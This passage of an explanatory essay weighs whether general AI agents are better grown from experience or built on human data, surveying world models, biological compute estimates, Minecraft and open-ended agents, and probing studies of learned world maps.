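This design eases a problem that held back Brooks's robots. His engineers had to work out by hand how each new module would interact with the old ones, but Yang's modules communicate in English, and an LLM can weigh their messages. Yang says a module for guessing other people's goals once needed its own training data and might still not work with the rest of the system, but now a written instruction is enough.

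Yang says his colleague Shuying once found that agents had planted torches all over the ground. Some agents had failed to find certain villagers and told the mayor, who organised a search party. The mayor's son, a recent convert to a parody religion about pasta, combined the search with a religious event and persuaded others to plant torches to guide the lost villagers home. According to Yang, the team had only told the priest to spread the religion and the mayor to run the town.

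The team ran simulations with more than 1,000 agents, but the game server could not keep up and some agents stopped responding. The published measurements come from smaller groups.

| Experiment | Agents and duration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | 25 agents working apart, 30 minutes | 17 kinds of item each on average, and fewer without the module that checks the results of actions |
| Relationships | 50 agents, over 4 hours | Agents' opinions of each other roughly matched their assigned personalities, but less so without the social modules |
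| Jobs | 30 agents, 20 minutes | Lasting roles such as farmer and guard, which did not last without the social module |
| Taxes | 25 taxpayers, 3 campaigners and an election manager, 20 minutes | Agents paid about 20 per cent, as the law required, and 9 per cent in one run after voting for a lower rate |
| Culture | 500 agents, a single run | Towns talked about different topics, and talk of the pasta religion was still spreading after two hours |

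The tax experiment is the most convincing, because payments stayed the same when the team also ran it with a law that votes could not change. Other results depend on doubtful measures. An LLM inferred each agent's job from its goals, and an agent counted as a convert if it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster".

People also supplied much of the social order. The team wrote the first tax law and the voting procedure, and Yang says the team prompted the agents to be sociable. *Project Sid* acknowledges that its agents cannot show how democracy or money might arise from nothing, because their LLMs were trained on text about both. It adds that the agents lack strong drives of their own, such as survival and curiosity.

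The Transmitter presents the project as a way to skip the long process of growing simple agents into complex ones. The project shows that an LLM and a modular agent can work well together. But the agents store their experience as memories, which leaves the LLM's weights unchanged, so the project provides little evidence of how far they could get by learning from experience. Their success at gathering also depended on which LLM they used, since GPT-4o was good enough but older models weren't.

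### A world model learned from video

Yann LeCun wants AI to learn first from human data other than text. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports his argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. His joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns a world model mainly from video.

A network could learn from video by predicting every pixel of the next frame, but much of this effort would be wasted. If someone throws a ball across a lawn, the path of the ball is predictable, while the exact position of each blade of grass is not. JEPA therefore predicts a summary of the scene. An encoder *E* turns what the camera sees into a list of numbers. A predictor *P* takes the numbers for the visible part of a video, *x*, and tries to work out the numbers for a hidden part, *y*:

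error = |*P*(*E*(*x*)) − *E*(*y*)|

Training reduces this error by adjusting both networks. Since unpredictable details would raise the error, the encoder tends to leave them out.

If the encoder gave every scene the same numbers, the predictor would always be right, but the model would have learned nothing. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by computing the target numbers with a second copy of the encoder, whose weights slowly follow the first copy's. *LeWorldModel* (2026), a newer design, adds a penalty when the numbers for different scenes become too alike, as *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) explains.

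Assran and colleagues, who worked with LeCun at Meta, trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then fixed its weights and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video, along with a record of the arm's movements. This predictor learned how each movement changes the scene.

To use the model, a person gives the robot a picture of the goal. The robot encodes the picture and its current view as numbers, predicts the results of many movements, and looks for one that would bring the scene's numbers closest to the goal's. Suppose a scene had only two numbers, currently (0, 4), and the goal was (3, 4). A movement predicted to give (1, 4) would leave a distance of 2, while one predicted to give (0, 5) would leave a distance of 3 + 1 = 4, so the robot would choose the first. The real model uses about 360,000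 numbers per frame. The robot predicts the results of 800 random movements, concentrates on the region around the best ones, and repeats this ten times. Then it moves, looks again and makes a new plan.

The team tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
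|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Each figure averages two sets of ten trials, so small differences aren't reliable, but most of these are large. Octo had also trained on far more robot data. In a separate comparison, a model that planned by generating video took four minutes to choose each movement. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds, although it evaluated ten times as many possibilities. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, cites this speed as an advantage of planning without pixels.

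The robots still needed a lot of help. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied pictures of two intermediate steps as well as the final goal. The team had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked. Prediction errors build up over longer plans, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

V-JEPA 2 is closer than an LLM to the kind of world model Sutton wants, because it predicts what will happen rather than what a person would say. But people steered the robot arms in its training footage, and the model neither received rewards nor learned from its own attempts. Like Project Sid, it has more of the first stage than the second.

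LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs to develop such models. The company holds that intelligence starts in the world, not in language, and plans to apply its models in industry, robotics and healthcare. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts its funding at $1.03 billion and reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in May showed that current models remain brittle. AMI Labs' statement of its aims includes no results. In September, Michael Rabbat, who leads the company's work on world models, said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

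Other research in 2026 has begun to add what V-JEPA 2 lacked. *LeWAM* (2026) trains a single model both to suggest actions and to predict their results, so it can act directly or plan first. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes how Ying Wang, with LeCun and others, developed a world model that adjusts during planning if, for example, an object is lighter than expected. This is a small step towards learning from experience after training.

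### Whether builders get locked in

Sutton's practical objection, that researchers who start with human knowledge get locked into it, applies to all these designs. He told Patel that this had always happened, though he could only speculate about why.

Go fits his account, since AlphaGo Zero easily beat the version of AlphaGo that had first learned from human games. StarCraft II is a counterexample. DeepMind's AlphaStar first imitated recordings of human players and then improved by playing against versions of itself. In "Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" (2019), Oriol Vinyals and colleagues report that versions trained without human data did much worse. A player has roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, so an agent is unlikely to find a good strategy by chance.

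LLM developers have also moved beyond imitation. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a pretrained model and applied reinforcement learning without first showing it human examples of how to reason. The company reported in "DeepSeek-R1" (2025) that the model's success rate on a mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to over 70. The most capable LLM agents now get much of their skill this way. If Sutton means that developers who start with human data will neglect experience, his claim has not held for these companies.

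People still choose the tasks, the rewards and the pretraining data, as Karpathy concedes, and these choices could limit what an agent discovers. The fairest test would give two identical networks the same amount of computation, pretrain only one on human data, and let both learn from experience. AlphaStar's developers came close to this test, and the agent pretrained on human data did better. The result might differ on a task where beginners often succeed by luck, or in a much longer run.

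## Whether general ability can be grown from nothing at a feasible cost

An agent that starts with little more than a learning rule has to reach general ability before its builders run out of time, money or chips. Evolution produced general ability from a simple start, but only by searching for hundreds of millions of years across a planet full of animals. Karpathy would substitute human data for that search, while Sutton hopes people can avoid most of it by writing a good enough learning algorithm.

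### Two estimates from biology

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model that could transform the economy, a slightly different target from AGI. Two of the estimates give a rough idea of the least and the most computation that growing an agent might take.

The lower one is the computation in a single human upbringing. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, and a person takes a billion seconds (about 32 years) to reach peak productivity, the total is

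10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

Cotra expected machines to need more than this. AlphaStar needed 10,000 human lifetimes of play, and babies may be born with a grasp of faces, objects and language that a machine would have to learn. Cotra therefore raised the estimate about a thousandfold. Cotra then raised it again, to roughly 10²⁸, because some company would probably have built such a model already if a much smaller amount were enough.

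The higher estimate covers every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. Cotra takes a tiny worm as the average ancestor, performing 10,000 operations a second, and supposes that about 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time. Together they performed 10²⁵ operations a second, and they had about 10¹⁶ seconds:

10²⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations

For comparison, Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the highest compute estimate for any training run was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About half of notable models, including many of the newest, have no estimate, so larger runs may exist.

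| | Operations | Compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| One human upbringing | 10²⁴ | About a thousandth |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| Upbringing, as adjusted by Cotra | 10²⁸ | 11 times |
| Evolution of nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | 100 trillion times |

The figure that applies to a grown agent depends on how good a learner its engineers can write. If they could write one as efficient as a newborn child, computation would hardly be an obstacle. Cotra puts the cost of AlphaStar's 10²³ operations at about $1 million, and at that rate the computation for a whole upbringing would have cost about $10 million at 2020 prices. Nobody has written such a learner, and the low figure doesn't measure how hard it would be to write one.

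If engineers instead had to search for the learner as blindly as evolution did, they would need an infeasible amount of computation. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training run would use as much computation as evolution did in about twenty years, but the rate is unlikely to last that long. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

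Engineers would probably not have to search as blindly as evolution did. Cotra points out that the number of animals depended on how many their surroundings could feed, and was probably far larger than a designer would need. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal can die in a flood. Cotra thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that the total computation evolution used, or less, would be enough with the methods of 2020, partly because AlphaStar could do far more than the earliest animals even though its training used less computation than a single second of evolution. But AlphaStar started from recordings of human players, so it is poor evidence about agents that start from nothing.

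Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had made a similar calculation with much wider limits. They estimated that repeating the evolution of nervous systems in a single year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, or about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ in all. They thought that avoiding evolution's waste might save 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude. Cutting Cotra's 10⁴¹ by 10 orders of magnitude would leave a job 10,000 times the size of GPT-6 Astra's training run, while cutting it by 25 would leave one that a home computer could finish in an hour. The evolutionary figure is therefore a very loose upper limit. It also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and a world for them to live in.

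### What our own evolution can show

The estimate of 10⁴¹ assumes that evolution would usually produce intelligence if it had that much computation. Shulman and Bostrom explain why our own existence is weak evidence for this. Even if only one in a billion planets with life ever produced intelligent beings, those beings would find that evolution had succeeded on their planet, because nobody on the others could notice the failures. In that case, an engineer might have to simulate a billion planets to be reasonably confident of getting intelligence.

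Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. On one view, your existence is itself a reason to favour theories on which many observers exist, which makes it very likely that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will object to settling a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. On the other main view, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all observers. Every observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so the fact that it evolved on ours doesn't show how easily it evolves, and we need other evidence to settle the question.

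Abilities that evolved more than once are one such kind of evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses developed memory, visual communication and tool use separately from us, and crows and elephants also became clever separately. Our existence requires only that these abilities evolved in our own ancestors, so the other cases suggest that getting from a simple nervous system to a crow's does not take extraordinary luck. But all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and only one surviving lineage reached human-level intelligence.

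The timing of intelligence on Earth is also evidence. Suppose intelligence required *n* hard steps in a row, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all the steps happened in time, the chance that they finished within the first fraction *f* of the habitable period is about *f*ⁿ. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have had 1.1 billion habitable years left, so *f* is about 0.8. With seven steps, the chance of finishing this early is 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent. With a hundred, it is about one in five billion, so a long series of hard steps is very unlikely.

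The same model weakens Brooks's argument that reasoning must be simple because it evolved so quickly. On planets where every hard step succeeded, each step took about the same time on average, however hard it was, so a short delay doesn't show that a step was easy. The model partly supports Brooks, because it implies that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But one hard step could stop the bottom-up route, especially if that step was language.

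### A small genome and a large brain

In "A Critique of Pure Learning" (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador asked how much of a brain evolution could have specified in advance. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. An adult brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. Recording one bit about each synapse would take 12.5 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times the size of the genome. Recording which of the brain's 86 billion neurons each synapse leads to would take about 36 bits per synapse, or about 600,000 times the size of the genome.

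Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The genome can't hold a full wiring diagram of the brain, so it has to hold rules for wiring the brain, such as which types of cell should connect to which. He argued that these rules give animals most of their abilities. A spider is born ready to hunt, and even animals that learn a great deal start with circuits suited to learning particular things.

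This partly supports the bottom-up route. The human genome holds whatever a newborn brain starts with, plus the instructions for the rest of the body, in less than a gigabyte, so a fairly short program can be enough to begin with. But it need not be as short as the five pages of code Sutton hopes for, which come to perhaps 15 kilobytes. The genome is 50,000 times larger.

A short program may also take a lot of computation to find. The combination of a twelve-digit lock fits on a scrap of paper, but guessing it may take a trillion attempts. "Encoding Innate Ability through a Genomic Bottleneck" (2024), by Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues, describes compressing the weights of several standard neural networks by orders of magnitude. Networks rebuilt from the compressed description performed almost as well before any training as fully trained ones, but the researchers got that description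 by training full-sized networks first.

Cotra also estimated how much computation it would take to search for a program the size of the human genome. If testing how well each candidate learned took several years of simulated life, the search would need about 3 × 10³³ operations, three million times as many as training GPT-6 Astra. Cotra doubted that even this would be enough. A mouse's genome has about as many base pairs as a person's, so by the same reasoning about $2 million should have been enough to produce a network the size of a mouse's brain that could learn a new game in minutes, but no such network existed in 2020.

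For the scaling route, storage sizes support Patel's objection to Karpathy's comparison between pretraining and evolution. A model with a trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, as much data as about 2,700 genomes, so most of what it holds can't correspond to anything an animal inherits. This is no reason to avoid pretraining, since a machine doesn't have to pass its knowledge through a genome.

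### Diamonds in Minecraft

Three projects in Minecraft give a small practical test of how much harder it is to train an agent without human data. To find a diamond, a player has to chop wood, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone, make a better pickaxe, find and smelt iron, make an iron pickaxe and then dig deep underground. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

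OpenAI's VPT, described in "Video PreTraining" (2022), started by imitating people. Bowen Baker and colleagues paid contractors to play Minecraft while software recorded every key press, then used the recordings to train a network to work out from video alone which keys a player was pressing. This network labelled about 70,000 hours of YouTube videos, and a second network learned from them to predict the players' actions. The second network then practised in the game, with a reward for each new item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

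*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023, published in *Nature* in 2025) describes DreamerV3, an agent that learns without recordings of human play. It builds a world model from its own play and uses it to simulate what would happen if it acted differently. Most of its training consists of learning to predict what it will see, so it learns something even when it finds nothing valuable, which is often.

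In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 using only recordings of the contractors' games from the VPT project. A network learned from these recordings to predict how the screen would change after each action. The agent first learned to imitate the players, then practised inside the network's predictions, and did not play the real game until the test.

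| | VPT | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human data | 70,000 hours of video and about 2,000 hours of contractors' play | None | 2,541 hours of contractors' play |
| Own play in the game | 16.8 billion steps, or about 27 years | 100 million steps, or about 58 days | None |
| Computation | 720 graphics chips for 9 days, then 80 chips and 57,000 processors for 6 days | 1 graphics chip for about 9 days | 256 to 1,024 specialised chips |
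| Result | Diamonds in 20% of 10-minute games | Every agent found a diamond at some point in training | Diamonds in 0.7% of 60-minute games |

DreamerV3, the agent that started from nothing, used by far the least compute to train, but it also had the easiest version of the task. VPT and Dreamer 4 saw only the screen and had to drag items around a crafting menu with a mouse. DreamerV3 received a list of what it was carrying, could craft an item with a single action, and could break blocks much faster than a human player can. Breaking a block normally requires holding a button down for a long time, which an agent trying random actions rarely does.

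The results also use different measures. VPT and Dreamer 4 report the share of games in which an agent succeeded, whereas DreamerV3 reports the share of agents that ever succeeded. The first version of the DreamerV3 paper reported that 40 agents together found diamonds in only 50 games. A full game lasted 36,000 steps, so these agents played at least 110,000 games and succeeded in fewer than one in 2,000. The final version of the agent was more reliable, but finding one diamond in 58 days is still a much lower standard than finding them in a fifth of all games.

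Comparisons within each project are more informative. Baker and colleagues gave the same reward to a network with random weights, and it never even learned to collect wood reliably. In a comparison by Hafner and colleagues, the version of VPT that had only imitated people made sticks in 53 per cent of games but rarely got further. So VPT needed both human data and its own practice. DreamerV3 later succeeded without human data, so VPT's random network must have failed partly because of its learning algorithm and its more difficult controls.

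Hafner and colleagues also compared different kinds of pretraining. They trained Gemma 3, a model that had already learned from a great deal of text and many images, on the contractors' recordings. It made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent of games, compared with 29 per cent for Dreamer 4. Gemma 3 did better than a network trained from scratch to imitate the same games, but worse than one that had first learned to predict video of the game. For this task, a world model was better preparation than general knowledge from text and images.

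With key presses for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the world model predicted the results of actions almost as well, by two standard measures of image quality, as one that had key presses for all of them. If this holds outside games, an agent could learn most of what it needs by watching and would have to act relatively little. That favours the combined route, but it would also make growing an agent much cheaper, because the agent could watch the world without needing anyone to describe it.

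None of the three agents started from nothing, because their designers knew which items lead to a diamond. The designers rewarded the agents for each item or, in Dreamer 4's case, told the agent which task to attempt next. DreamerV3 used the same settings in many other games and control tasks, which shows that its algorithm is general. But it trained a new network for each task, so no single agent became more general.

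### One agent, many small games

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) is a better test of generality. "Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space" (2023) describes how the agent learned without human examples in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with about 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task has a goal and a set of rules, some of them hidden. For instance, the agent might have to hold a yellow cube when the room contains none. It has to discover by experiment that a black pyramid turns into a yellow cube when the pyramid touches a purple ball. The agent gets several attempts at the same task.

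AdA practised on billions of these tasks, and the training program chose ones that were neither too easy nor too hard for it. DeepMind then fixed AdA's weights and gave it new tasks that people had designed. It experimented, remembered what had worked, and improved within a few minutes, at about the same speed as human players. Larger networks, longer memories and a bigger pool of tasks all improved its performance.

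AdA weakens Cotra's objection from the mouse because it learns new games in minutes, although these games are much simpler than most video games. It also shows that trial and error can produce a form of in-context learning without any human text. Engineers don't have to write the fast learning method by hand if a slower one can discover it.

However, DeepMind supplied the objects, the physics, the types of rules, the format of the goals and the reward. The 10⁴⁰ tasks are different combinations of these parts. An agent can become good at such combinations without getting better at tasks made of other parts, and the experiments did not test AdA outside XLand.

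### Evolution without a fixed goal

Researchers in open-ended evolution want environments that keep producing new challenges without people designing each one. In "Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer" (2019), Rui Wang, Clune and colleagues presented POET, which starts with a simple two-legged walker on flat ground. POET repeatedly makes altered copies of its obstacle courses, keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and trains a walker on each. It also tries walkers on each other's courses. Walkers trained from scratch on some courses failed, but POET solved those courses with walkers that had first learned on others. This is good evidence for growing skills in stages, at least when nobody knows the right stages in advance.

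POET eventually ran out of new challenges. In "Enhanced POET" (2020), Wang and colleagues counted the new kinds of course that the system had both created and solved. The count for the original POET levelled off after about 20,000 rounds, because it could only change a few features, such as the width of the gaps. A new version used small neural networks to draw the ground in any shape, and its count was still rising when the run ended after 60,000 rounds. Although the landscapes became more varied, the creatures could still only walk.

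Stanton (2017), in *Simultaneous incremental neuroevolution of motor control, navigation and object manipulation*, tried to evolve simulated three-dimensional creatures that could go beyond walking and acquire a series of increasingly complex behaviours. The creatures forgot earlier skills as they adapted to later tasks, and when a task was much too hard, they all failed equally, so selection could not favour any of them. Cycling successive generations repeatedly through the full range of tasks worked better than moving steadily from easy tasks to hard ones. With this method and a specially designed control system, the creatures learned to cross rivers, which required planning as well as walking. Stanton chose the tasks and the creatures' bodies, so the system still depended on its designer for each new kind of challenge.

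Alastair Channon's Geb is a simulated world in which creatures with evolved neural networks fight and reproduce. The designer sets no tasks, so a creature's success depends on leaving descendants in competition with the others. *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (2019) reports that the complexity of the most complex creatures stopped increasing when Channon enlarged only the world or only the limit on network size. When he enlarged both together, it kept increasing for as long as he ran the system, in some cases for years.

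But complexity in Geb increased only with the logarithm of the population and of the network limit. If making both ten times larger adds one unit of complexity, adding ten units requires making both ten billion times larger. Geb is therefore good evidence that growth need not stop, but continued growth might require very large increases in size. Hand-layered robots levelled off because their designers could no longer coordinate the parts. Geb needs no such coordination. However, its measure of complexity counts the working parts of a creature's network, which does not directly measure intelligence.

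The textbook chapter *Open-ended Neuroevolution* describes open-endedness as still a challenge, especially for evolving general agents. Some of POET's successors use LLMs to address this. OMNI-EPIC (2024), from a group that included Clune, uses an LLM to write new environments in code and judge which would be interesting. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues, keeps a growing collection of coding agents that rewrite their own software. In one experiment, their success rate on a test of software repairs rose from 20 to 50 per cent, although the weights of their LLM did not change. These systems use human ideas about what is worth learning, so they belong to the combined route. Their success suggests that inventing good challenges was a large part of what earlier systems lacked.

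### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a single agent that learned very different domains in turn, without pretraining on human data and without having its weights reset between domains. It might learn to play Minecraft from the screen, then to control a robot arm, then to repair software. If it needed much less practice than a fresh agent to control the arm, and less still to repair software, it would be acquiring general ability. If it needed as much practice as a fresh agent in each domain, it would have learned several narrow skills in one network.

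A fair test would also need a rule about what counts as human data. Software is full of words that people chose, including comments, and an agent that repairs it will eventually read them. It seems reasonable to let the agent read whatever it finds while working, as a child machine would, as long as nobody has trained it on a library of text beforehand.

The agent's developers would have to report their full spending, including on failed runs, along with the agent's hours of experience and everything they built into the rewards and the environment. They should also repeat the experiment with several budgets. If ten times the computation let the agent master many more domains, even an expensive first result would be encouraging, because computation gets cheaper. If each tenfold increase added only one more domain, as in Geb, a company taking the bottom-up route could hardly catch up with one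 that started with human data.

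## Whether text teaches a model about the world

Human data give a developer a head start only if a model learns from them about the world as well as about how people talk. Sutton told Patel that a world model would let an LLM predict what will happen, but that LLMs can only predict what a person would say. In his view, LLMs imitate people, who have a model of the world, without acquiring one. Patel thought a network could hardly imitate trillions of words without modelling what they describe.

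The two kinds of prediction overlap, because much of what people write records what happened. The log of a computer session shows the computer's response after each command, so a network that predicts the next line has to predict what the computer will do. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) suggests that predicting the next token across varied enough data may teach a network about actions and their effects. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) treats language as a compressed record of events, and says models learned from it should be better at abstract and causal relations than at exact quantities and perception. For example, a novel may mention that a cup fell and broke, but will rarely give the cup's speed.

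People who ask whether LLMs "have a world model" may be asking whether a model uses any internal picture of a situation to make predictions, whether that picture stays accurate in unfamiliar situations, or whether the model corrects it when something unexpected happens. The answers can differ. For example, a tourist's paper map is a picture of the city, but it may be wrong about the suburbs, and it won't change when a street is closed.

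### The dictionary problem

Sutton's objection resembles one older than LLMs. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compared a program that manipulates symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never gets from the words to the things they stand for. Harnad's solution was to connect some symbols to the senses. A system that can recognise horses and stripes can then learn "zebra" from a description. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, explains that a learner who knows enough words through the senses can learn the rest from definitions.

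*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad criticised only symbolic AI, which Brooks also opposed, and that Harnad's solution combined symbols with neural networks. Many current LLMs have some of the connection he wanted, since they also process images and other kinds of data, as the post *Robot-Use Agents* notes.

The dictionary argument is also about what words mean to a system, which is separate from whether it predicts correctly. Someone who had memorised every Chinese book might know how the words for fire, smoke and water relate to each other, and correctly predict what follows "she poured water on the fire", without being able to recognise a fire. Researchers can test whether a network learns such relations between words.

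### A board the model never saw

The best-known test uses Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player has to know the colours of the discs to know which moves are legal, and a list of moves doesn't show those colours.

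In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each square was one of 60 words, and nothing in the data stated that C4 is next to B4. After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, down from 93 per cent before training. Memory can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers removed every game that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, from the training data.

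To find out whether the model kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe. The probe takes the numbers that one layer of Othello-GPT produces after a series of moves and predicts whether each square is empty, black or white. They trained it on positions labelled with the true board and tested it on others. Using the best layer, it got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong. A probe of an Othello-GPT with random weights got about 26 per cent wrong, so the probe alone could not account for the low error rate.

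The probe showed that the information was there, but not that the model used it. The researchers therefore changed the model's activity in the middle of a calculation. If the probe read square E6 as white, for example, they adjusted the numbers until it read black, let the model finish, and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted an error for each illegal move it predicted and each legal move it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the model's original predictions. They also tested 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, for which the model could not have memorized the right moves. The average there was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for the original predictions.

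Later work strengthened the result. Li and colleagues needed a fairly complex probe, which leaves some doubt about how much of the board the probe computed itself rather than read from the model. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a much simpler probe is enough if it classifies discs as "mine" or "the opponent's" instead of black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board from them with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

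### Directions through Manhattan

A model can choose legal moves almost perfectly and still have learned very little about the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

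For a more demanding test, they used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They wrote routes as lines of text, each giving a start, a destination and a series of directions such as north or north-east. One model trained on the shortest routes between places, and another on routes that wandered at random. When asked for new routes, both gave valid directions 99 per cent of the time, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route in 97 per cent of cases.

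Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the map that the directions implied. They had a model produce routes between 6,400 pairs of places, and a program traced each route turn by turn, starting from the real intersections. The program used real streets where it could and drew a new one only when no real street fit the directions. Even for the model trained on random routes, the resulting map included streets running in impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. They also added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random.

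They also tested how the model handled detours. At each turn, with a certain probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one and let the model continue. The table shows how many of the resulting routes were valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random routes | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

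The model trained on random routes was larger and had seen about thirty times as many routes, but this doesn't explain the difference. Another model of the same size, trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes, succeeded only 3 per cent of the time when the chance of a detour was 10 per cent. The same pattern appeared in Othello, where a model trained on championship games failed as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves, while one trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly.

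This gives Sutton's view some support, because human writing is more like expert play than random wandering. People usually do sensible things and write about those, so a model may learn little about what would have happened if they had acted differently. The internet contains many accounts of mistakes, but an agent that acts for itself can try whatever it is unsure about.

### An accurate map, badly used

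Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a nonsensical map of Manhattan from a model's directions, though Transformer describes their result as showing such a map inside the network. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the model trained on random routes and found an accurate map.

At 99.6 per cent of intersections, the researchers could detect the taxi's presence from the model's activity at least nine times out of ten. They also replaced the activity pattern for the taxi's current intersection with the pattern for one next to the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the model then chose the turn that led from the new intersection to the destination, which it never did without the edit. Another pattern indicated the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, the model still made legal turns but became much worse at reaching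 distant places.

Beckmann and colleagues traced the model's failures to losing track of its position. The patterns for different intersections overlap, and on long routes the pattern for the true position can become so weak that another one dominates. The model then makes a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at its true position. Rides in training typically began nine moves from the destination, but those in the map test began 32 moves away. When the researchers strengthened the correct pattern, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, but success on a difficult detour test rose only from 63 to 72 per cent.

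In the model trained on shortest routes, only 13 per cent of intersections could be identified as reliably. Both models learned by predicting the next direction, so prediction can produce a good map, but this depends heavily on what the data cover. Even a model with a good map may give bad directions in unfamiliar conditions.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts well also learns the underlying law. Kepler predicted planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their paths. Newton's laws gave the same predictions and also applied to other problems. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated planets until it could predict orbits in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it briefly on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet.

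If the network had learned something like Newton's laws, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict forces well, but its predictions were poor. The formulas that best fitted them looked nothing like Newton's law and differed from one set of solar systems to another. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) links such failures to a network's inductive biases, the kinds of pattern that its design and training make it quick to learn. If so, a different design might succeed on the same data.

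The network had seen only coordinates, but an LLM has read physics textbooks, so the experiment is better evidence about whether a model can discover unknown laws through prediction than about whether it can learn known ones from text. But an LLM may not consistently apply what it has read. In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about three people in three seats, and it solved every one that had a definite answer. They then gave it pairs of different clues that left the same seatings possible. It should have accepted the same further clues in both cases, but it scored only 0.21 out of 1 on this test.

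### Predicting what an action will do

Developers can also train a language model on the results of actions, which weakens Sutton's contrast between what to say and what will happen. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models that read an agent's action, such as a command or a tap on a screen, and predict what the computer will return. It also cites an earlier finding that ordinary LLMs were unreliable at simulating text-based games, so this training may be necessary.

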